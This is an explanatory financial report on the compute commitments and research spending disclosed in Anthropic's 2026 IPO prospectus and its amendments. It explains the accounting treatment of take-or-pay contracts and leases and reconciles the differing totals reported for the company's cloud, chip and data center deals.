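# Anthropic's compute commitments and research spending, as disclosed in its 2026 IPO prospectus

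## What the prospectus is and how to read its compute figures

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published the prospectus for its stock market listing on 26 October 2026. Its contracts for compute (AI chips, with the data centers, power and networks to run them) came to between $542 billion and $567 billion, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). In an amended version of 10 November, Anthropic put the total at $900.9 billion, according to *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (EconoTimes, 2026). Most of the $8.9 billion of compute that the company used in the first half of 2026 went to research and development, and an estimated less than a third served customers, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026).

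The $8.9 billion is the cost of six months that have already passed, while the $900.9 billion is due over roughly the next two decades, much of it for capacity that suppliers have not yet delivered. Comparing the two figures, or comparing either with a year's revenue, requires some knowledge of how company accounts treat a contract before and after delivery.

### Anthropic and its revenue

Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and five others founded Anthropic in 2021. The company sells access to Claude as a chatbot, a coding tool and a service that other firms build into their own products, directly and through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). Usage-based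 sales, in which customers pay for the work the models do, made up 80% of first-half revenue. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, pointed out that much of this revenue comes from customers with no long-term commitment, while the compute contracts can bind Anthropic for years.

Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against both the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that purpose as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. The company still reports its costs and contracts under the same rules as any other listed US company.

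### The S-1 and its amendments

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually a Form S-1 for a first sale. Journalists use "S-1" and "prospectus" almost interchangeably, although the prospectus is strictly the part of the form that goes to investors. Anthropic's is 318 pages long and contains the accounts, management's discussion of them, a description of the business and a long list of risks.

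SEC staff review a prospectus for missing or unclear disclosure but do not vouch for it. The cover carries a notice that the SEC has neither approved the shares nor "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus. Legal liability is a stronger check on the numbers, since investors can sue the company, its directors and the banks that sell the shares over a material misstatement.

A registration statement by law takes effect 20 days after filing unless the company postpones that date. Anthropic, like most companies that list their shares, included a clause on the cover postponing it until the SEC declares the statement effective. Until then, nobody may sell the shares, and the company can still change the text and figures. Anthropic warned on the cover that the information "is not complete and may be changed".

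The prospectus changed a good deal. Anthropic announced on 1 June that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft, and the public version of 26 October still had gaps. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, noted that the price range and number of shares were blank, and that the total for compute commitments read "more than $" with no figure after it. Readers had to add up the separate contracts, and they reached different totals. Forlini's was $542 billion to $567 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) went through the document section by section and arrived at roughly $800 billion.

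The accounts in the October version also stopped at 30 June. Some commentators suspected Anthropic of hiding its third quarter. Mowshowitz disagreed, because the quarter had ended only 26 days before the filing and he doubted that the company could prepare full statements to the standard of an S-1 in that time. He expected them in the next amendment, and they appeared there on 2 November. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, explained that a first amendment usually either answers comments from SEC staff or updates the accounts, and that this one updated the accounts. Anthropic also filled in the blank total, at $895.4 billion, and raised it to $900.9 billion eight days later.

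The last missing details of the offering appeared in mid-November. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, lists 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each. The SEC declared the registration effective the next day. Anthropic and a few existing shareholders then sold 1,127 million shares at $83 each, including extra shares that the banks had an option to buy. Anthropic (2026) announced that the sale closed on 20 November and brought the company about $91.6 billion before fees.

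Because of these revisions, a compute figure from the prospectus means little without its filing date. The commitment to Google's cloud, for example, was $114.5 billion on 26 October and $121.3 billion a week later, and both figures were correct for their dates.

### Which figures an auditor has checked

SEC rules require an independent accounting firm to audit the annual statements in an S-1, the latest of which for Anthropic cover 2025. The rules do not require an audit of statements for part of a year, and Rijo noted that the accounts to 30 September 2026 are unaudited. So the 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion was audited, but all 2026 figures for revenue and compute expense are the company's own.

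The commitment totals are even further removed from an audit. The $895.4 billion is a sum of signed contracts, including some that Anthropic signed after 30 September, when even the unaudited accounts end. Its size depends on which contracts management counts and how it treats clauses that allow either side to withdraw.

A few figures in the prospectus follow management's own definitions instead of standard accounting. For the first half of 2026, Anthropic reported an operating loss of $693 million and an "adjusted" operating income of $1.62 billion, which excludes stock-based pay and non-cash charitable contributions. Compute counts in full as a cost in both figures.

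### One contract followed through the accounts

Accountants distinguish between expenses, liabilities and commitments, which headlines tend to confuse. An expense is the cost of what a company used up in a period. A liability is what the company already owes on the date of the balance sheet, whether for something it has received or for another reason. A commitment is a promise to buy in future. Until either side performs its part, the promise normally stays off the balance sheet, and the company describes it in the notes to the accounts.

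Suppose a hypothetical company agrees to rent $10 billion of cloud capacity over five years, $2 billion a year, and 80% of it is take-or-pay. A take-or-pay clause requires the buyer to make a minimum payment whether or not it uses the capacity. Here the minimum is $1.6 billion a year, or $8 billion in all. The company pays for the other $2 billion of capacity only if it uses it. The table shows one way the five years might go, in billions of dollars.

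| | Capacity used | Expense | Cash paid | Liability at year end | Minimum still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At signing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.0 |
| Year 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 6.4 |
| Year 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 4.8 |
| Year 3 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Year 4 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Year 5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |

When the company signs the contract, its income statement and balance sheet do not change, and the $8 billion minimum appears only in a note to the financial statements. A newspaper might report the deal at $10 billion, which would also be fair.

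In year 2 the company uses its full $2 billion of capacity but ends the year with the last bill, for $0.5 billion, unpaid. It still records an expense of $2 billion, and the unpaid $0.5 billion is a liability until the company pays it early in year 3. Similar timing differences partly explain why Anthropic's operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash in the first half despite an operating loss. Anthropic attributed the improvement in its cash flow partly to when customers paid it and when it paid its suppliers.

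The clause adds to the company's expense only in year 3, when demand falls and the company needs just $1.2 billion of capacity. It still owes $1.6 billion, so its expense includes $0.4 billion for machines it did not use. Over the whole term it spends $9.4 billion for $9 billion of use, which matches neither the $8 billion in the notes nor the $10 billion in the newspaper.

If Anthropic spends less than the minimum in its large cloud contracts with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, which the contracts call a true-up, according to Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*. However, the suppliers earn the money only as they build the capacity and hand it over, and Anthropic can cancel any block that Microsoft fails to deliver. The minimums therefore still apply if Anthropic's demand falls, but are much less certain if a supplier is late.

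Part of Anthropic's total consists of leases, which follow a different rule. If the invented company had leased its own chips for $2 billion a year, it would have recorded a liability on the day it took them over. At 6% interest, with rent due at the end of each year, that liability would be about $8.4 billion. The company would also record an asset of similar size for the right to use the chips. Before the handover, the lease would appear only in the notes, like a purchase contract. A company can sign leases for hundreds of billions of dollars of data centers and equipment and show very little debt for them until the buildings open.

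*Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic's compute expense rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion at a yearly rate. In its 10 November filing, the company put the payments due in the 12 months after 30 September at $70.7 billion. Payment dates and expense dates do not match exactly, as year 2 of the example shows, but existing contracts point to a yearly bill well above the current one.

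### Where compute appears in the income statement

Technology companies commonly sort their costs by purpose, so the compute that runs finished models for customers (serving compute, or inference) falls mostly under cost of revenue, the cost of delivering what the company sold. Compute used to develop new models, through experiments, data generation, training and testing, falls under research and development.

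The sorting matters because gross profit, the figure many investors look at first, is revenue minus only the cost of revenue. Suppose the invented company earns $3 billion in year 1 and spends $2 billion on compute, with $0.6 billion going to serving and $1.4 billion to research. If serving compute is its only cost of revenue, its gross profit is $2.4 billion, or 80% of sales. Subtracting the research compute as well leaves $1 billion, or 33%. Which figure is fairer depends on whether the company could stop the research and keep its customers.

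Anthropic groups its costs by what it bought. Franzen lists $8.95 billion for compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, $3.15 billion for personnel, and $3.17 billion for sales, marketing and partnerships. Operating expenses totaled about $17 billion. Subtracting them from revenue gives the whole operating loss, so there is no separate cost of revenue. The compute line therefore covers both training runs and customers' questions, and the research share has to come from a breakdown elsewhere in the filing. Revenue per compute dollar, a ratio that Anthropic tells investors it wants to improve, also counts compute for both research and customers. Forlini put it at a little over two dollars for the second quarter.

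Anthropic's first-half net loss of $80.7 billion has little to do with compute. Of that loss, $72.4 billion came from revaluing convertible notes (loans that turn into shares) and similar instruments, whose value rose along with Anthropic's own. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, ranked the net loss among the largest half-year losses of any company. The revaluation charge took no cash out of the company, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) lists it separately from the $693 million operating loss, which includes compute costs.

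## October 2025 to October 2026: the deals known before the filing

Before the S-1 came out, the public learned of Anthropic's compute contracts one at a time, from press releases and the filings of publicly traded suppliers. Most announcements gave the capacity in gigawatts (GW), a measure of the electrical power a data center can draw. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Announcements included prices less often and seldom gave the length of the contract.

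### Google, Fluidstack and Microsoft in autumn 2025

On 22 October 2025, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Google in Talks on Multibillion-Dollar Cloud Deal* put the value of a coming agreement in the "high tens of billions of dollars". Anthropic confirmed the deal the next day in *Expanding our use of Google Cloud TPUs and Services*. It planned to use up to one million TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, and expected well over 1 GW of capacity to come online in 2026. It gave the price only as "tens of billions of dollars" and did not say how long the deal would last.

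Three weeks later, on 12 November, Anthropic (2025) announced a $50 billion investment in data centers that it would build with Fluidstack, a British company. The first sites, in Texas and New York, would open during 2026. Anthropic forecast 800 permanent jobs and 2,400 construction jobs, but did not give the total capacity in gigawatts or say how long it would take to spend the money. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025), this was the first major build-out Anthropic had taken on directly instead of through cloud companies. The word "investment" left it unclear whether Anthropic would pay for the buildings during construction or rent them for years afterwards.

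The Microsoft deal followed on 18 November. Anthropic (2025) committed to buy $30 billion of capacity on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and to contract "additional compute capacity up to one gigawatt", running on Nvidia systems. That wording suggests the gigawatt came on top of the $30 billion, but elsewhere in the announcement Anthropic described its initial commitment as up to one gigawatt in all. It gave no end date. Microsoft and Nvidia also agreed to invest in Anthropic.

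### Google with Broadcom, and Amazon, in April 2026

On 6 April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and the chip company Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of TPU capacity, starting in 2027. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, called it Anthropic's "most significant compute commitment to date", but the company gave no dollar figure. Google Cloud (2026) said part of the capacity would come through its cloud service and part as TPUs supplied through Broadcom.

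Broadcom's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a notice to its shareholders, put Broadcom's share at about 3.5 GW. Broadcom also cautioned that Anthropic's use of the capacity "is dependent on Anthropic's continued commercial success", a warning missing from Anthropic's press release. The parties were still in talks with "operational and financial partners", so at least some of the arrangements for deploying the chips were unsettled. A month later Anthropic listed the whole agreement at 5 GW, which would leave about 1.5 GW to come through Google Cloud.

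The only public price for this deal came from a leak. On 5 May, *Anthropic Commits to Spending $200 Billion on Google's Cloud and Chips* (Muppidi, Woo and Efrati, 2026) cited one person with knowledge of the deal as saying that Anthropic planned to spend about $200 billion with Google over five years. Google publishes only a total for its cloud backlog, the value of services that customers have contracted for but not yet received. The backlog roughly doubled in the first quarter to more than $460 billion, and The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years* relayed an estimate that Anthropic made up over 40% of it. That estimate assumes that the first-quarter total already included the contract, which the companies announced on 6 April, after the quarter had ended.

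Amazon's deal, announced on 20 April, was described in the most detail. Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years to Amazon Web Services (AWS) for up to 5 GW of new capacity, with nearly 1 GW to be available by the end of 2026. The money covers several generations of Trainium, Amazon's AI chip, and its general-purpose Graviton processors. Anthropic also has an option to buy later generations of Trainium. Amazon published the same sum, term and capacity.

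Even so, the price and the capacity are hard to reconcile. If $100 billion paid for 5 GW over ten full years, each megawatt would cost $2 million a year. Peterson (2026), in *Anthropic*, an analysis for 22V Research, put recent deals for Nvidia capacity at about $16 million per megawatt a year, and a "powered shell", a building with electricity but no chips, at $2 million. Amazon's chips may be cheaper than Nvidia's, and the capacity will arrive in stages, but these seem unlikely to explain an eightfold difference. More plausibly, the $100 billion is a minimum and the 5 GW a maximum, in which case using all of the capacity would cost a good deal more.

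### SpaceX in May 2026

On 6 May Anthropic announced in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would take all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis. The site would provide more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips within the month. Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) that the companies did not disclose the terms.

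The terms of Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX became public two weeks later because SpaceX was preparing its own stock market listing. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while the capacity ramped up, according to SpaceX's S-1 of 20 May (quoted in Willison, 2026). The contracts also covered part of a second site, Colossus II, which Anthropic had not mentioned. Either side could end them on 90 days' notice. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), an analysis based only on public documents, SpaceX's June prospectus put the capacity at about 325,000 chips across the two sites and stated that notice could be given only after the first three months.

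The contract would bring SpaceX nearly $45 billion over its full term, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Of that, $43.75 billion would come from the 35 months at the full fee. But after the first three months, Anthropic could leave by paying for another 90 days, or about $3.75 billion. An outsider adding up Anthropic's commitments could therefore justify counting either the full-term total or the 90-day payment.

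### What outsiders could add up

By the summer of 2026 the main public information looked like this:

| Announced | Supplier | Capacity | Sum | Term | Who disclosed the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 October 2025 | Google | Up to 1 million TPUs; well over 1 GW in 2026 | "Tens of billions" | Not stated | Anthropic |
| 12 November 2025 | Fluidstack | Not stated | $50 billion | Not stated | Anthropic |
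| 18 November 2025 | Microsoft | Up to 1 GW | $30 billion | Not stated | Anthropic |
| 6 April 2026 | Google and Broadcom | 5 GW, about 3.5 GW of it through Broadcom | About $200 billion, unconfirmed | Five years from 2027, unconfirmed | A source quoted in the press |
| 20 April 2026 | Amazon | Up to 5 GW | More than $100 billion | Ten years | Anthropic and Amazon |
| 6 May 2026 | SpaceX | More than 300 megawatts at the first site | $1.25 billion a month | To May 2029, with 90 days' notice | SpaceX |

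The total depended on which evidence an analyst accepted. Amazon's $100 billion and SpaceX's $45 billion came to about $145 billion. On 6 September, AllMind added up the figures in Anthropic's own announcements of deals with Amazon, Fluidstack and Microsoft and got more than $180 billion, or about $225 billion with the SpaceX deal at full term. AllMind left Google out of both totals because Anthropic had never given a precise figure for it and AllMind did not use press reports. Including the leaked $200 billion figure for Google would have brought the total to about $425 billion.

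Adding up the deals also risked counting some money twice. Anthropic had called the April agreement with Google and Broadcom "a major expansion" of its $50 billion commitment from November. It did not say whether any of the new chips would go into the Fluidstack buildings, or whether the $50 billion included chips.

Suppliers' accounts gave little detail about the contracts, despite their size. In July, *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, counted 999 SEC filings since January that named Anthropic, most from investment funds that held a stake in the company. It found that the two largest compute deals, with Google and Amazon, appeared in the suppliers' filings only as part of larger totals. Google included its deal in its cloud backlog, and Amazon mentioned an "amended commercial arrangement" without giving a price.

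AllMind disagrees with Cape Fear Advisors about Amazon, quoting Amazon's quarterly report as recording "more than $100.0 billion over 10.0 years". They may differ because Cape Fear Advisors worked from the report Amazon filed in April, while AllMind also had the 31 July report. AllMind does not say which report it is quoting.

Smaller suppliers often disclosed more about their deals with Anthropic, since a contract too small to matter to Google's results can be a major event for them. TeraWulf, a data center company, reported a 20-year lease to Anthropic of about 401 megawatts in Kentucky. However, Cape Fear Advisors found a deal with the cloud company CoreWeave, reportedly worth $6.8 billion, in a CoreWeave press release but in none of its SEC filings. Broadcom, which guaranteed $29 billion of debt for a company that buys TPUs and leases them to Anthropic, named Anthropic in its press release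 but wrote only "a customer" in its filing.

Peterson estimated from the announced deals that Anthropic's computing capacity would grow from 2 GW at the start of 2026 to more than 30 GW by the end of the decade, but noted that the timing could be imprecise. Part of the projected increase came from a conference call in early September, when Broadcom indicated that demand from Anthropic would be 5 GW in 2027 and 10 GW in 2028. Broadcom's April filing had mentioned only 3.5 GW.

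In mid-October, the newsletter writer Michael Parekh multiplied 15 GW by a typical construction cost of $50 billion per gigawatt and got $750 billion. A week later, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, pointed out that a draft of the prospectus contained roughly the same number. The match is partly luck, because the two figures measure different things. Parekh estimated what all the companies involved would spend on chips, buildings, power and networks. Anthropic's partners and their lenders would spend much of that money. The draft's figure was what Anthropic itself might pay under its contracts, which run for different lengths of time and include the suppliers' profit.

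### The drafts of September and October 2026

In late September, before the S-1 was public, Reuters reported on a version of Anthropic's prospectus that listed $518 billion of compute commitments. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) describes them as largely impossible to cancel. *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (PYMNTS, 2026) says the money was due over the next decade, most of it on take-or-pay terms. The sum was more than double AllMind's highest total from three weeks earlier.

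On 20 October the Wall Street Journal reported on a newer draft, which put possible compute costs at $750 billion. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 compute plans are ‘highly uncertain’, analyst says*, and Parekh relayed its main components:

| Component of the 20 October draft | Amount |
|---|---|
| Google Cloud | $111 billion |
| Amazon Web Services | $110 billion |
| Microsoft | $31 billion |
| Nscale and Lambda, which rent out Nvidia chips | Up to $86 billion |
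| Other cloud contracts (by subtraction) | At least $112 billion |
| **All cloud contracts, over seven to ten years** | **About $450 billion** |
| Leases of TPUs through Broadcom | More than $160 billion |
| Deals still under negotiation | Up to $150 billion |

The cloud contracts and the Broadcom leases together come to more than $600 billion. This figure is comparable to the outside estimates, which included only deals already announced. The other $150 billion was for contracts that Anthropic had not signed and might never sign.

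Outside estimates were nearly right for the deals whose prices Anthropic had published. The Amazon figure rose from "more than $100 billion" to $110 billion and the Microsoft figure from $30 billion to $31 billion, adding only about $11 billion to the total. The Google and Broadcom deals added far more, because AllMind had no figure for either and they came to more than $271 billion in the draft.

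The leaked $200 billion does not match any line of the draft. It is much more than the $111 billion for Google Cloud and much less than the combined total for Google and Broadcom. The source may have been describing an earlier version of the deal or counting some of the Broadcom chips as spending with Google. If the cloud contract was the only Anthropic commitment in Google's backlog, Anthropic's share of the spring total would have been about 24% instead of more than 40%.

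Deals with Nscale and Lambda were another large addition. Parekh linked such deals to a statement in the draft that Anthropic had sought more capacity than its big cloud partners were willing to provide. Those partners also increasingly saw it as a competitor. Anthropic was therefore also leasing and developing its own data centers, in some cases with operators that had short track records.

The "other" cloud contracts are harder to trace. If Anthropic included the full term of the SpaceX contract and the reported price of the CoreWeave contract in this category, the two would account for about $52 billion of the $112 billion. At least $60 billion would come from suppliers or contract extensions that neither Dina nor Parekh identified.

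Before September, SpaceX's was the only large contract whose cancellation terms were public, and either side could leave it at three months' notice. The draft showed that most of the $450 billion in cloud contracts was noncancelable, and that those with Google, Amazon and Microsoft were take-or-pay. Parekh noted that Anthropic could still leave a $45 billion deal with Nscale under certain conditions.

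## 26 October 2026: the cloud contracts and their totals

In its public filing of 26 October, Anthropic named its main cloud suppliers and gave the sums it had committed to them. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute* that these commitments total at least $389.9 billion for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, and at least $475 billion with the smaller cloud companies Nscale and Lambda included.

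These figures probably explain the "other" cloud contracts in the draft of 20 October, which came to at least $112 billion and whose supplier was not known. That amount lies between the $84.5 billion given for SpaceX in the September draft and the $120.5 billion in the public filing. Anthropic and SpaceX had kept adding to their deal since May, when it was worth about $45 billion.

### The terms, supplier by supplier

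| Supplier | Sum | Start | End | Does Anthropic pay for capacity it does not use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 | July 2033 | Yes, up to the minimum |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 | April 2036 | Yes, up to the minimum |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 | May 2033 | Yes, but it can cancel capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
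| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | May 2026 | 2029 | Yes, but either side can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Nscale | About $45 billion | Late 2027 | After six years | Payment depends on delivery |
| Lambda | About $40 billion | – | – | Payment depends on delivery |
| AMD | More than $20 billion | – | – | Amount not fixed |
| Google and others, for more TPUs | $125 billion to $150 billion | 2028 | Deliveries until 2031 | Amount not fixed |

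The sums and end dates for the first four suppliers come from Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026). The Nscale figures come from August press reports, and the Lambda figure is Kahn's total minus the sums for the other five suppliers. The AMD figure is from the September draft.

According to Sean, Anthropic signed its Google contract in March 2026 and amended it several times up to October. The minimum commitment rose with the amendments, from $111.1 billion in the September draft to $114.5 billion in the public filing. Anthropic signed the Amazon contract in April. It must make up any shortfall under the two contracts, subject to what Zinner describes as certain adjustments and exceptions, so the combined $224.5 billion is close to a strict minimum, but not quite one.

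Anthropic can end its Google, Amazon or Microsoft contract early only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it. It can't leave because demand for Claude or the market price of compute falls. This matters most for the Amazon contract, which lasts ten years and will span several generations of chips.

Anthropic can also cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered. This right could matter soon. Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was running late (GPUs are the type of chip that Nvidia and AMD sell), and Anthropic's payments were due to begin in November. Microsoft did not say whether the delay affected Anthropic's blocks.

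Microsoft's minimum changed the most of the three in the weeks before publication, rising from $31.4 billion in the September draft to $44.9 billion in the public filing. Zinner gives the end date as May 2033, while Sean, who read the amended filing a week later, gives it as June.

SpaceX, which some reports call xAI or SpaceXAI, offers much looser terms. Anthropic and SpaceX signed a series of agreements between May and October 2026, all for Nvidia capacity. The monthly bill will reach about $3.1 billion when the last of the capacity arrives, which Anthropic expects in December. Neither side can leave during the initial periods, which end in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. After that, either side can give 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors (2026) calculated in *Anthropic, Amended* that Anthropic could leave the first agreement by early April and the second by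 the end of May.

At $3.1 billion a month, the six months from December to May would cost at most $18.6 billion. Anthropic will pay most of the $120.5 billion only if both companies want to continue. While the agreements last, SpaceX is by far the most expensive supplier. Its full monthly rate is about $37 billion a year, compared with about $34 billion for Google, Amazon and Microsoft combined. Sean calculated the combined figure by spreading the three companies' minimums evenly over their contract terms, using the slightly higher figures of 2 November.

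Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to drop SpaceX first, once cheaper long-term capacity comes online. But SpaceX has the same right to leave, and it could use that right to demand a higher price if Anthropic's other suppliers are late.

### Contracts that depend on someone else's money

Nscale, a London-based company, would supply 460 megawatts from a campus in West Virginia, using Nvidia's next-generation Vera Rubin chips. The Energy Mag's *Anthropic Secures 460 MW at Nscale Campus in $45 Billion Deal* reports that the first chips are due in late 2027 and that the whole campus would cost about $71 billion, including $47 billion for chips and an on-site power plant.

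At $45 billion over six years, Anthropic would pay about $16.3 million per megawatt a year. That is close to the $16 million Peterson gave for recent deals on Nvidia capacity, so the contract appears to cover finished capacity at the market price. The same calculation for Amazon gave only $2 million, which makes the Amazon contract look even more like a minimum for part of the promised 5 GW.

Nscale has to borrow or raise most of the money for its campus. The amended filing of 2 November included a "best efforts" obligation, under which Nscale must try seriously to obtain financing but does not guarantee that it will succeed. According to Cape Fear Advisors, $34.9 billion of Lambda's contract ends if Lambda cannot secure the lease on the building where the chips would go. That is nearly all of the deal, which Vested Finance's *Anthropic’s $35 Billion Cloud Deal Shows Just How Expensive the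 AI Race* valued at roughly $35 billion in August.

These conditions may be hard to meet. On 25 October Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that debt markets had "almost entirely shut off access to money" for companies that depend on AI data centers for their revenue. Musk is not neutral, because SpaceX competes with Nscale and Lambda for Anthropic's business. Still, Nscale and Lambda lack the large established businesses that Google and Amazon can borrow against.

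If the financing fails, Anthropic loses the capacity but owes nothing for it. A conditional contract therefore carries less financial risk than a take-or-pay contract of the same size, but a greater risk that Anthropic won't have the capacity it planned to use.

The AMD deal was even less settled. In the September draft, AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's stock and to supply capacity that Anthropic expected to cost more than $20 billion. By 2 November the deal was conditional on terms yet to be agreed, including pricing, financing and "other purchase and capacity terms".

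The largest amount without a fixed price is for TPU capacity from 2028 to 2031, from several suppliers including Google. Zinner describes the purchase as a commitment, whereas The Culled Criterion's *Can AI Revenue Growth Pay for a $637 Billion Compute Tab?* calls it optional. These descriptions differ less than they seem to, because Anthropic has agreed to buy, but what it pays depends on how much capacity the suppliers deliver, how they deploy it, the price, and whether they meet certain conditions. Anthropic therefore left the estimate of $125 billion to $150 billion out of its table of contractual commitments.

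This capacity may also explain the leaked figure of $200 billion for Google over five years. Zinner could not tell whether the leak and the $114.5 billion minimum referred to the same agreements. If Google supplied somewhat more than half of the extra TPU capacity, Anthropic's total spending with Google would be about $200 billion. The later deliveries would also fit a five-year period starting in 2027.

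### Rebuilding the totals

Because Anthropic had left its own total blank, journalists and analysts had to choose which of these contracts to add up. Three of the published totals can be rebuilt from the suppliers' figures, given here in billions of dollars:

| Component | September draft | Seven suppliers | Everything with an estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 111.1 | 114.5 | 114.5 |
| Amazon | 110.0 | 110.0 | 110.0 |
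| Microsoft | 31.4 | 44.9 | 44.9 |
| Chip leases through Broadcom | 161.2 | 161.2 | 161.2 |
| SpaceX, at most | 84.5 | 120.5 | 120.5 |
| Nscale and Lambda | – | About 85.5 | About 85.5 |
| AMD | 20.0 | – | 20.0 |
| TPUs for 2028 to 2031 | – | – | 125 to 150 |
| **Total** | **518** | **637** | **782 to 807** |

The $518 billion figure comes from the September draft, not from the public filing. KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* carries the Reuters report, which lists all six components. Anthropic stated in the draft that about 80% of the sum was noncancelable or payable regardless of use. The components for Google, Amazon, Microsoft and the Broadcom leases total $413.7 billion, or 79.8% of the sum, which supports that statement. The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months* gives almost the same total, but it counts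 deals made over 11 months and may not include the same components.

The Culled Criterion published the $637 billion total on the day of the filing. The total covers seven suppliers and consists of $431 billion in minimum spending or rent and $206 billion in "up to" or pay-on-delivery amounts. The first amount matches the commitments to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom, and the second matches those to SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda. This is the most useful of the published totals because it separates firm commitments from loose ones. It excludes AMD and the later TPUs.

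The mix of commitments also changed in the month between the September draft and the public filing. The amount Anthropic must pay regardless of use grew by only $17 billion, while the rest roughly doubled, so the fixed share of the total fell from 80% to 68%. Headlines about the rising total therefore overstated the growth in what Anthropic was bound to pay.

Mowshowitz, Parekh and Downing all arrived at about $800 billion. Parekh's list by partner starts with about $161 billion for the Broadcom leases and $115 billion for Google Cloud. Adding AMD and the later TPUs to the seven suppliers gives $782 billion to $807 billion, so they probably included both, or at least the TPUs. Only a little over half of this total is firm. Downing's headline calls it $800 billion in "TPU and GPU contracts", but the $110 billion for Amazon mainly buys Trainium chips, which are neither.

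The $750 billion figure first appeared in reports about the 20 October draft. Kahn used the same total for the public filing and explained it as the $475 billion in cloud contracts plus "deals to lease computing chips". The Broadcom leases account for only $161 billion of the remaining $275 billion. The rest most likely comes from the TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031. The cloud contracts, Forlini's figure of $125.2 billion for five-year leases, which excludes interest, and the top TPU estimate of $150 billion add up to $750.2 billion. The match may be a coincidence, as Kahn could also have taken the number from the earlier reports.

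### The $417 billion deal that did not happen

Forlini's total of $542 billion to $567 billion is the sum of the TPU estimate of $125 billion to $150 billion and a $417 billion deal. According to Forlini, Anthropic signed the deal with various providers on 31 December 2025, with starting dates in 2026 and 2027 and terms of one to 20 years.

Anthropic cannot have signed such a deal on that day. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that the company's fixed or minimum purchase commitments came to $54.6 billion at the end of 2025. Leases signed but not yet started added another $50.2 billion, for a total of about $105 billion, a quarter of the supposed deal. Anthropic also signed the large contracts separately, with Google in March 2026, Amazon in April and SpaceX from May onwards. The terms range from one year to 20,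 which is unlikely for a single contract.

The most likely explanation is that someone misread a note to the accounts. Companies must describe important events that happen between the end of the financial year and the date they issue its accounts. Such a note typically begins with words like "subsequent to December 31, 2025" and lists what the company has signed since. If so, the $417 billion would be the total of many agreements from 2026.

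The growth in Anthropic's commitments fits this reading. Its purchase commitments rose by $211 billion in the first half of 2026, to $265.6 billion, and agreements it signed or amended after 30 June added about $245 billion. The two increases total about $456 billion. The contracts in a note covering most of this period could easily have totaled $417 billion, although it is unclear exactly which contracts that number includes.

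Even with the date corrected, Forlini's total is hard to compare with the others. Forlini listed the $125.2 billion of rent separately from the total, but the $417 billion may already include some leases.

### Nearly $900 billion

The listed supplier contracts total $807 billion when each is counted at its highest value, so they don't support Gizmodo's tally of nearly $900 billion.

A larger total requires figures from the notes to the accounts, which group the contracts by type instead of by supplier. On 30 June, Anthropic had $265.6 billion of purchase commitments and about $321.4 billion of leases that had not started. Adding the $245 billion from later agreements gives $832 billion, and the TPU estimate would bring the total to between $957 billion and $982 billion. Adding Forlini's $417 billion, the $321.4 billion of leases and the top TPU estimate gives $888 billion, which is closer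 to Gizmodo's number.

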